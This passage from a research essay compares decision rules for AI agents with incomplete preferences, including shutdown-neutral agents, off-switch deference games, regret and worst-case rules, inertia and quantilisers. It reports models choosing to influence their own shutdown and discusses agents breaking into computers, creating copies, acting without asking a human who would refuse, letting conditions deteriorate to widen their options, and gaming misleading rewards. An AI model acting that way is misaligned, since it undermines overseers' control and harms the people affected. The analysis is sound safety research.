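The change in the second and third rows is encouraging because the training prompts involved no uncertainty about shutdown. But a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence its shutdown. An agent with a 30% chance of doing so at each opportunity would do so at least once in ten opportunities about 97% of the time. In the tests, models only chose between described options, so the results don't show how a more capable agent would behave if it could interfere with its shutdown.

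### No restraint within one length

The third option in the example, breaking into another firm's computers, scores higher than leaving the overseer alone, whether the run is short or long. A neutral agent must therefore break in, even though this also raises the chance of a long run from 50% to 99%. Neutrality stops an agent from accepting a loss to change its shutdown time, but it permits an action that changes the shutdown time as a side effect if the action raises the score at every length.

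The trained Qwen model followed this pattern. In a control test, influencing shutdown raised the score at each length, and the model tended to do it. The trained Llama model still tended to avoid influencing shutdown, which the theory doesn't predict.

In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal accepts that the preference structure doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents if doing so looks good enough at every length. The defender adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that capable copies without this feature would be hard to make. The defender also argues that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its attempts, so people would probably notice them. These replies don't help if the harmful action is the most effective way to do the task.

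Usefulness, the usual measure of success, has the same gap. It is highest when the agent takes the top-scoring trajectory of its chosen length, so training rewards the optimisation that can lead to extreme options.

A longer menu therefore affects a neutral agent much as it affects an ordinary maximiser. In the real world, nearly every action leaves some chance of every shutdown time. If all the options share the same set of possible lengths, Neutrality+ ranks them all by a single sum, and the agent must choose the top one. If the score at each length counted only livelihoods, the agent would have had to choose the mine when the valley's planners found it, and later the drained river basin. Maximality with a second function for wildlife would at least have let it choose something else.

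A designer could combine the two ideas, because the proposal requires preferences between many pairs of equally long trajectories, but not every pair. The agent could then have separate functions for livelihoods and wildlife at each length. But if each plan has a fixed length, more bad plans can remain permissible, because the agent doesn't compare plans of different lengths. For example, an excellent two-month plan can't rule out a wasteful one-month plan. With 1,000 random plans of the same length and two independent functions, maximality permits 7.5 plans on average. If the same plans are spread evenly over ten lengths, it permits about 5.2 at each length, or 52 in total.

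Benavoli and colleagues propose a different solution to the shutdown problem. They give the agent a lexicographic preference, which ranks plans first by whether they follow the human's current instruction to shut down or stay on, and uses the task score only to choose between equally obedient plans. No plan the agent discovers can then make disobedience worthwhile. They prefer this to adding a bonus for obedience to the task score, because the bonus would have to exceed anything the agent could gain on the task by disobeying. A bonus of 100 points is enough while disobedience gains at most 60, but not once the agent finds a disobedient plan that gains 150. The necessary bonus also grows with the number of tasks. Even with a lexicographic preference, the agent still maximises its task score among obedient plans, however harmful the highest-scoring one is in other ways.

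### Choosing over time

Critics of incomplete preferences object that an agent with such preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the council's agent holds plan A, which scores 5 for livelihoods and 5 for wildlife. If someone offers it plan B, at (6, 3), it may accept because neither plan dominates the other. It may then trade B for a worse version of A, at (4, 4), because B doesn't dominate that plan either. The agent has now exchanged A for a plan that is worse on both functions.

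Sami Petersen proposed a rule that prevents this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Roughly, the agent compares whole plans at the start, rules out any that are worse than another available plan, and then takes only steps that fit one of the remaining plans. It may finish with A or B, but not with the spoiled version of A. If it has traded A for B, it will refuse the second offer, though it could accept that offer if it had started with B. In the earlier example, the rule would also stop an agent from betting on X on Monday and against X on Tuesday, provided it foresees Tuesday's offer.

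This protects the agent from waste but still allows extreme options that are efficient. An agent that holds A may exchange it for H, the drained river basin at (40, −500), if nothing on offer dominates H. Small trades can also add up to an extreme outcome. A hundred trades that each gain one point for livelihoods and lose five for wildlife total (100, −500), and the rule permits the whole series if no other series beats it.

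Repeated choices under the rule may also make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Suppose that on Monday the agent can add either 3 points to livelihoods or 1 to wildlife, and on Tuesday it can add either 1 point to livelihoods or 3 to wildlife.

| Monday's choice | Tuesday's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Livelihoods | Livelihoods | (4, 0) |
| Livelihoods | Wildlife | (3, 3) |
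| Wildlife | Livelihoods | (1, 1) |
| Wildlife | Wildlife | (0, 4) |

Considered separately, each day's offer leaves both choices permissible under maximality. Over the two days, however, (3, 3) dominates (1, 1), so an agent that chooses wildlife on Monday must choose it again on Tuesday. Having given up three points for one on Monday, it must also accept better terms later. Each choice narrows the range of exchange rates that fit the agent's behaviour, and after many varied offers an observer may not be able to tell it from a maximiser with one fixed rate.

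The agent's preferences are still incomplete at the start, when three of the four totals are open to it. But an agent whose early choices happen to favour livelihoods at a very high exchange rate must keep favouring them whenever the terms are at least as good, and may end up with an extreme result. In the shutdown proposal, settling on an exchange rate between long and short runs would defeat the purpose, because an agent that consistently favoured long runs would have a reason to resist shutdown.

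### A robot that can act, defer or do nothing

Benavoli and colleagues develop a design in which the agent can ask a human before acting. They start from a game that Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017. A robot with a new plan can carry it out at once, do nothing, or defer to a human, who either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, which it has to learn from her choices.

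In the first case, the human has a single utility function, and the robot thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to her, compared with 0 for the status quo. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If she makes no mistakes, deferring to her is worth 5, because she will allow the plan only if it is worth 10. This advantage depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot knows her utility function and that she sometimes makes mistakes, deferring is never the best action, because her decision can only add errors. In 1,000 simulated games where robots learned from 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her utility never deferred.

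A person who must choose between options she can't compare will look erratic to a robot that assumes she has one utility function. If the robot is also certain of that function, it will stop deferring to her, even if she is fully rational. Benavoli and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which she can leave options unranked and the robot compares vectors of scores by dominance.

In this version, she allows the plan only if it is better than the status quo on all her functions. She would therefore reject H, which scores (40, −500) against the status quo's (0, 0). Benavoli and colleagues add that when the robot's own actions are incomparable, it "remains undecided, no action is taken". The river basin is safe whether the robot defers or stays undecided.

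The permissive rules would not guarantee this result without the instruction to do nothing. Acting at once gives (40, −500), while deferring and doing nothing both give (0, 0). None of these actions dominates another, so maximality permits the robot to drain the basin without asking. E-admissibility also permits this. A drawback of the instruction is that it would block a plan at (1,000, −1).

Benavoli and colleagues also state that if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain about her functions, no other action dominates deferring to her. That appears to hold only when she is sure to find either the plan or the status quo better. This fits their remark that the results concern cases where one action is strictly better. Suppose the robot knows that a plan would serve one of her two values and damage the other, but not which, so the plan is equally likely to score (10, −4) or (−4,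 10). Either way, she would find it incomparable with the status quo and switch the robot off, so deferring scores (0, 0). Acting at once has an expected score of (3, 3), which dominates deferring. Maximality therefore requires the robot to act without asking, even though it knows she would refuse.

The proof extends an inequality from the single-function case to each function separately. This would work if deferring always secured the better score on each function, but a person who keeps the status quo whenever her functions disagree gives up the gains along with the losses. The problem also arises with much more extreme plans. If the scores were (1,000, −900) or (−900, 1,000), acting at once would have an expected score of (50, 50), so the robot would again have to act without asking.

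### What learning can remove

A defender of permissive rules can reply that a more capable system will also learn people's values better. If learning removes functions from the admissible set, the rules may permit fewer extremes even as the menu grows. Two examples from Benavoli and colleagues help to test this reply.

In the first example, a person has one utility function over acts represented by numbers between 1 and 9. The robot starts with a wide range of possible functions and learns from her comparisons, such as a preference for 6.5 over 3.5. Many different functions still fit after eight comparisons, but after 30 the range is much narrower and the robot's best estimate closely matches her ordering. The robot had several functions only because it lacked the evidence to identify the right one, as in Levi's account of imprecise judgement. Evidence rules out the wrong functions, along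 with any extreme acts that only those functions ranked first.

In the second example, the person has two functions, and the robot sees which acts she keeps open when she chooses from a set. The table shows three of the acts.

| Act | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

She keeps only 6.8 when offered 2.8 and 6.8, since 6.8 is better on both functions, but she keeps both options when offered 5.2 and 6.8. The robot recovers the shape of both functions from 100 such choices among 60 acts. More evidence would make the robot more certain that she accepts both 5.2 and 6.8, but would not reduce her two functions to one. In the valley, a robot that had learned everything about the council's values would still find that H was best for livelihoods, and both maximality and E-admissibility would still permit H.

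The second example also shows a limit on what the robot can learn about extremity. Compared with 5.2, act 6.8 gains 0.37 on the first function and loses 5.83 on the second. The robot can't infer this imbalance from her choices, because they depend only on the order of the scores on each function. She would choose between these two acts in the same way whether the second function gave 6.8 a score of 8.87 or −500. To learn how large the differences are, the robot would need other evidence, such as her choices between lotteries.

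The robot also has to look for the right number of functions. In the second example, Benavoli and colleagues fix the number at two. A robot that assumed only one would have to treat her acceptance of both acts as indecision, and might then settle on a trade-off that she doesn't endorse. Benavoli and colleagues answer critics who want AI systems to use sets of probabilities by stressing that a robot can learn incomplete preferences with precise probabilities. It could assign 90% probability to a person having one pair of functions and 10% to her having another. More evidence would change these percentages, but the conflict between the two functions in the correct pair would remain.

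Better knowledge can even enlarge the permitted set. While the robot doesn't know which of the two values its plan would damage, the plan has an expected score of (3, 3), and maximality permits only acting at once. Once the robot learns that the score is (10, −4), the cautious option of keeping the status quo is permissible again, because averaging no longer hides the conflict between the two values.

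A robot also has to keep learning as it gains new options. Comparisons between acts from 1 to 9 provide little information about an act at 40, so a robot that became able to perform it would again face a wide range of possible functions. It could ask the person about the new act, but her answer would help only if she could foresee what the act would do.

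## Adding a second rule to narrow the choice

When a permissive rule allows several options, an agent can use a second rule to choose among them. Some second rules work much better than others as the number of available options grows.

The second valley shows the differences. Suppose investors have withdrawn from the business park, G, and the council has ruled out the untreated mine, D, because F dominates it. Four plans remain besides the status quo at (0, 0). Later the planners find H, which drains the river basin. The table gives each plan's worst score and its largest regret, which is the furthest it falls short of the best available plan on either function.

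| Plan | Livelihoods, wildlife | Worst score | Largest regret without H | Largest regret with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 5 | 15.5 | 35 |
| B | 6, 3 | 3 | 14.5 | 34 |
| C | 3, 6 | 3 | 17.5 | 37 |
| F | 20.5, −10 | −10 | 16 | 19.5 |
| H | 40, −500 | −500 | not available | 506 |

### The best worst case

The worst-case rule picks the plan whose lowest score is highest, which is A, with a lowest score of 5. Neither finding H nor admitting weighted averages changes the result. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*, call this rule Γ-maximin and point out that interval dominance always permits its choice. Maximality does too. E-admissibility may not, since in the first valley the worst-case rule would pick the compromise at (4, 4), which E-admissibility excludes.

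The worst-case rule ranks each plan by a single number, its worst score. It therefore satisfies property alpha, and the chosen plan's worst score cannot fall as the menu grows.

Levi uses the worst case only to choose among the E-admissible options. If weighted averages are admissible, those options are A, C and F, and the council chooses A because it has the best worst-case score. If only the two original functions are admissible, the options are C and F, and the council chooses C. Adding H changes the E-admissible set in both cases, but the council still chooses A with averages and C without them.

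Levi's order of steps can remove the cautious plans before the council looks at worst cases. Suppose averages are admissible and the planners have only A, B and C, so Levi's rule picks A. They then find X, at (40, −10). C scores highest when the weight on livelihoods is below about 0.30, and X scores highest above that, so A drops out and the rule picks C. The rule rejected C from the smaller menu, so picking it from the larger one violates property alpha. If the planners also find Y, at (−10, 40), then either X or Y scores at least 15 at every weight, while A, B and C never score more than 6. Levi's rule must then choose between two plans that each score −10 on one of the functions. The worst-case rule applied to the whole menu would still pick A.

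Lotteries weaken this protection. A coin toss between X and Y averages 15 on both functions, so an agent that scores lotteries by their averages prefers the toss to A under either version of the rule. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds X or Y and would rather have A. Clifton objected to the same reversal in Thornley's case.

The worst-case rule needs a common scale, so its choice depends on where each function's zero is set. If the council adds 10 to every wildlife score, the rule picks B instead of A. If it adds 600 instead, livelihoods becomes the lower score for every plan, and the rule picks H. The second step of Levi's rule has the same problem.

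Setting the status quo to 0 on every function fixes the worst part of this problem. The status quo's worst score is then 0, so the rule never picks a plan that scores below the status quo on any function, whatever units the council uses. The units still affect which of the remaining plans it picks.

### Regret

Minimising the largest regret picks B from the first four plans. The best available scores are 20.5 for livelihoods and 6 for wildlife, and B falls short of them by 14.5 and 3. Adding H raises the best livelihoods score to 40 and B's largest regret to 34. F's is now the smallest, at 19.5, so the council switches from its farmland plan to a mine. The council would never adopt H, whose own largest regret is 506, but H's high livelihoods score shifts the choice to F because F also does well on livelihoods.

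Even an unexceptional new plan moves the choice away from B if it scores more than 22 for livelihoods, however badly it scores for wildlife. If H scored more than 526.5 for livelihoods, the rule would pick H.

The switch from B to F violates property alpha, because the rule rejected F when the menu was shorter. Discarding plans that aren't E-admissible before calculating regrets doesn't fix the problem. If averages are admissible, adding H changes the choice from A to F. If only the two functions are admissible, adding H changes the choice from F to C, because H replaces F as the best plan for livelihoods and F is no longer E-admissible. The change is an improvement here, but it is just as erratic.

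Comparing regrets requires a common unit but not a common zero. Adding 600 to every wildlife score leaves all the regrets unchanged, because each plan's score and the best available score both rise by 600. But multiplying the wildlife scores by ten can change the choice. Among the first four plans, B's largest regret would rise to 30 while A's stayed at 15.5, so the rule would pick A.

### Leaving the status quo only for something better on every function

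The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule of inertia for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent keeps the status quo unless it finds an option that dominates the status quo. From (0, 0), the rule allows the council to move to A, B or C, which each improve both livelihoods and wildlife, but not to F or H, which are worse for wildlife than doing nothing. Like maximality, the rule doesn't need a common scale.

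A larger menu helps here, because whether a plan dominates the status quo doesn't depend on the other plans available. New plans can add to the list of acceptable moves but can't remove any. Every plan on the list is better than the status quo on every admissible function. The agent can then apply maximality to the list, which would discard A, B and C if G became available again. Both steps satisfy property alpha as long as the status quo stays fixed.

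The main drawback is that the agent may find no acceptable move. A plan at (1,000, −1) fails the test, as it did in Benavoli and colleagues' example, where the robot had to stay undecided. How often an agent finds an acceptable move depends on the number of functions and on how good the status quo already is. The table gives the average number of plans that dominate the status quo when the plans' scores are independent and normally distributed.

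| Admissible functions | Status quo equal to the average plan: of 1,000, of a million | Status quo one standard deviation better on every function: of 1,000, of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250, 250,000 | 25, 25,000 |
| 5 | 31, 31,000 | 0.1, 100 |
| 10 | 1, 980 | 0.00001, 0.01 |

With five functions and a fairly good status quo, a menu of 1,000 plans will almost certainly contain no acceptable moves, while a menu of a million will contain about a hundred. With ten functions, even a million plans will almost certainly contain none. Adding functions as a precaution therefore makes maximality more permissive but inertia stricter.

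A second drawback is that what the rule permits depends on what counts as the status quo. If the treated mine, F, is already running, none of A, B and C dominates it, because closing the mine would destroy livelihoods. Inertia then keeps an extreme plan in place until an option like G becomes available. If instead doing nothing would let the valley flood, so that the status quo scored (−20, −20), F would dominate it and the rule would permit the mine. An agent that can let things deteriorate before it chooses could widen its options this way.

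The order of discovery also matters if each move creates a new status quo. A council that finds and adopts B first can't later move to A or C, because each is worse than B on one function. Similarly, a council that finds A first can't leave it. Each step is safe by the council's standards because no function's score ever falls, but the agent gives up path independence, so two councils with the same values and the same four plans can end up choosing different ones.

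Inertia also does not protect a value that the admissible set leaves out. With the three budget functions that ignored heritage, inertia would let the council take all the money from heritage, and a longer menu would contain more options like that.

Lotteries also create a loophole. Neither X nor Y dominates the status quo, but a coin toss between them does, because its average result is (15, 15). A designer could close the loophole by requiring every possible result of an action to beat the status quo. But almost any real plan could turn out worse than doing nothing, so this stricter test would rule out nearly every plan.

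### Shortlists with a fixed limit

A person supervising the choice may want to see several options, but not thousands. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, note that maximality can return anywhere from one option to all of them, and that none of the standard rules lets the decision maker control the number. They design two rules that return at most k options, where the decision maker chooses k in advance.

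Both rules ask how much the decision maker could lose by leaving an option off the list. If a is on the list and b isn't, the regret is the largest amount by which b beats a on any admissible function. The calculation works like a game against an opponent:

- In the minimax version, the decision maker first commits to one listed option, and the opponent then names the unlisted option that causes the most regret.
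- In the maximin version, the opponent names an unlisted option first, and the decision maker replies with the listed option that leaves the least regret.

Each rule chooses the list of k options that minimizes the resulting regret. If that regret is negative, the list contains all the maximal options, and the rule returns only those.

With k = 1, both versions are the same as ordinary regret, so they return B at first and F once H is available. With k = 2, both return A and F from the first four plans. Leaving out B and C adds little regret, since each beats A by only one point on one function. After the planners find H, both versions return B and H. Keeping A and F would give a regret of 19.5 because the list omits H, while a list of B and H has a regret of only 14.5 from omitting F.

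Limiting the number of options therefore doesn't limit how extreme they are. H is on the list of two because it is so far from the other plans, much as a bounded archive tends to keep isolated candidates. B is on that list only after H is added, which violates property alpha. Raising the limit can also remove options. With only the first four plans available, B is chosen when the limit is one but not when it is two. Nakharutai and colleagues give an example with the same pattern.

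They prove that the list from either version always includes at least one maximal option but may also contain dominated ones. To see how often this happens, they generated 500 random menus of 20 options each, six of them maximal, with 20 probability distributions over five possible states of the world. The table shows how often every option on the list was maximal.

| Length of list | Minimax version | Maximin version |
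|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 100% |
| 6 | 44.0% | 100% |

In a second test, the limit equalled the number of maximal options. The maximin version's regret was negative every time, a reliable sign that the list had captured all of them. On menus with ten maximal options, the minimax version's regret was negative in only 28% of cases. Nakharutai and colleagues therefore recommend the maximin version whenever the computation is feasible for the decision maker. The minimax version is fast, but finding the maximin version's best list involves an NP-complete problem. No known method for this stays fast on large menus, though short lists remain manageable.

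The two versions can also produce quite different lists. In an example about predicting three yes-or-no labels, all eight possible answers were maximal. When the list was limited to two answers, the minimax version chose two that disagreed on every label, and the maximin version chose two that differed only on the most uncertain label. A supervisor may learn more about the range of possibilities from two opposite answers, but the choice between them also matters more.

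### Preferences that come in degrees

Vinding proposed graded comparisons in the 2026 cluelessness competition to avoid sudden jumps in maximality's verdicts. Suppose a plan's expected value lies between a trivial loss and a gain of a million. Under maximality, the plan is incomparable with doing nothing until a tiny piece of evidence raises the lower end above zero, at which point it abruptly becomes better. Vinding thinks the strength of a preference should change gradually instead.

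His illustrative formula keeps dominance where it exists. If neither of two options dominates the other, it takes the range of each option's expected values, from lowest to highest. The degree to which a is better than b is

(midpoint of a − midpoint of b) / (half the width of a's range + half the width of b's range).

If the value of a ranges from −1 to 100 and that of b from −100 to 1, a is preferred to b to degree 0.98, close to the full preference of 1 that dominance gives. A small certain benefit also affects the degree. If an intervention is certain to do 1 unit of good and its remote effects could range from −100 to 100, it is preferred to doing nothing to degree 0.01.

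On the council's menu, F has a midpoint of 5.25 and A has a midpoint of 5, so F is better than A to degree 0.016. H has a midpoint of −230 and is worse than A to degree 0.87. Adding H doesn't change how the other plans compare, so the ordering satisfies property alpha, which regret does not. But with only two functions, the midpoint is the same as the equal-weight average. The rule therefore orders the plans as an ordinary maximiser of that average would, which reintroduces the arbitrary exchange rate that incomplete preferences were meant to avoid. The formula also requires the two functions to share a unit and a zero point.

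It also doesn't rule out extreme plans. A plan at (1,000, −900) has a midpoint of 50 and is better than A to degree 0.047. Vinding suggests using the degree to guide how much to stake on an option and how much effort to put into finding out more. A donor can divide a budget this way, but a council can't drain just 5% of a river basin. If the council simply takes the option with the higher midpoint, it will choose the extreme plan.

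One of the competition's judges objected that midpoints violate independence, the principle that consequences common to both options shouldn't affect which is better. Vinding gave an example with four admissible probability functions.

| Option | Expected value on each function | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Second | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| First, with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
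| Second, with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The background adds the same amounts to both options (−1, −1, 1 and 1), and the agent can't affect it, yet the preference reverses. Vinding replied that this might reflect a real disagreement about what a comparison should take into account, and that it can happen only where maximality gives no ranking. That is a fair answer if the alternative is to have no ranking, but an agent's choice of plan for one valley could still depend on events that neither plan changes.

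DiGiovanni had some sympathy with the criticism of maximality but thought the original problem would return. Once he accounted for all the consequences people haven't thought of, he saw no reason to think the upper end of an option's range was larger or smaller in magnitude than the lower end. The degree of preference would then be too vague to guide anyone. Vinding accepted that some comparisons would remain indeterminate but expected far fewer than under maximality.

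They also disagreed about Vinding's recommendation to do research and build up flexible resources, such as money and capable people. Vinding recommends this partly because it would let later altruists act on considerations nobody has yet noticed. DiGiovanni answered that any concrete strategy for doing this could have large unintended effects, such as on which values or institutions become permanent, and that these could outweigh the intended ones. Vinding replied that large uncertain effects weaken a comparison without making it meaningless. Their dispute depends on whether the evidence favours one end of the range, and no formula can settle that.

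A commenter raised a more basic objection. If a probability function is in the admissible set only because the evidence doesn't exclude it, its membership gives no basis for weighting it, and a midpoint uses information that the set doesn't contain. Vinding doubts that plausibility is all or nothing, and would consider adding a plausibility ranking to the set, which none of the permissive rules assume.

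### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

A quantiliser avoids extremes by choosing at random from the better part of an ordinary distribution of actions. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in *New paper* (2015). Her motivating example is an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a full definition for distributions that come from human demonstrations. The agent ranks the demonstrated actions by a utility function, keeps the top fraction q, and picks among them in proportion to how often people take them. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that anyone ever takes.

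Suppose councils facing this choice adopt A 400 times in 1,000, B 300 times, C 290 times, F nine times and H once. A quantiliser ranks the plans by livelihoods alone. For simplicity, assume the only hidden harm is H's damage to wildlife, which is 500 points in one case and 50 in another.

| q | Chance of H | Average livelihoods | Average less a harm of 500 | Average less a harm of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
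| 1 | 0.1% | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 7.6 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 22.5 | −27.6 | 17.5 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 40 | −460 | −10 |

A quantiliser limits hidden harms because it is never more than 1/q times as likely as people are to take a given action. If these harms average k in ordinary behaviour, they average at most k/q for the quantiliser, even if nobody knows which actions cause them. Carey sets out Taylor's proof that no other strategy gives a better guarantee than a suitable quantiliser when the unmeasured part of an action's value can only lower the total.

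The difficulty is choosing q. Too large a q wastes the agent's abilities, and too small a q turns the agent back into a maximiser. The best threshold in the table is 0.5 if H does 500 points of hidden harm and 0.01 if it does 50, so the designer would have to know the size of a harm that, by assumption, the utility function doesn't measure.

The guarantee has other limits. Carey shows that if the unmeasured part of the value could be any amount of good or harm, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the possible harm has a limit but the possible good has none, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from anything in between. The guarantee is also weaker when an agent quantilises each step separately instead of the whole plan. With q = 0.1, quantilising whole plans makes a harmful plan at most ten times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, but quantilising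 each of ten steps separately could make it up to ten billion times as likely.

A quantiliser responds differently from the other rules to a longer menu. If H is a new discovery that no council has ever adopted, it has zero probability in the ordinary distribution, so the quantiliser never picks it. It never picks G either, the business park that beats the older plans on both functions. Extra capability then brings no new dangers or benefits unless the designer updates the distribution. Similarly, best-of-n sampling makes an answer at most n times as likely as the original language model did, so n plays roughly the role of 1/q.

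Quantilisers are less consistent than most of the other rules. They can pick a dominated option, such as the untreated mine, D, which would rank near the top for livelihoods alongside F if some councils had adopted it. They also violate property alpha, because adding bad options to the distribution makes them less selective. Suppose councils choose A and B equally often and q is 0.5, so the quantiliser always picks B. If a plan that is worse for livelihoods then takes over half of ordinary practice, A and B both fall within the top half, and the quantiliser sometimes picks A.

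Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling over. Another was a pinball game in which an agent could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilisers did better by the true measure than agents trained to maximise the misleading score. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in the third task, driving a car up a hill. The pinball result is surprising because pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. However, learned agents only approximate the ideal quantiliser and learn from a sample of demonstrations instead of the full distribution.

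Nobody has settled how to build a quantiliser for harder tasks. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a contributor who favours training AI systems to be risk-averse calls how to train one an open problem.
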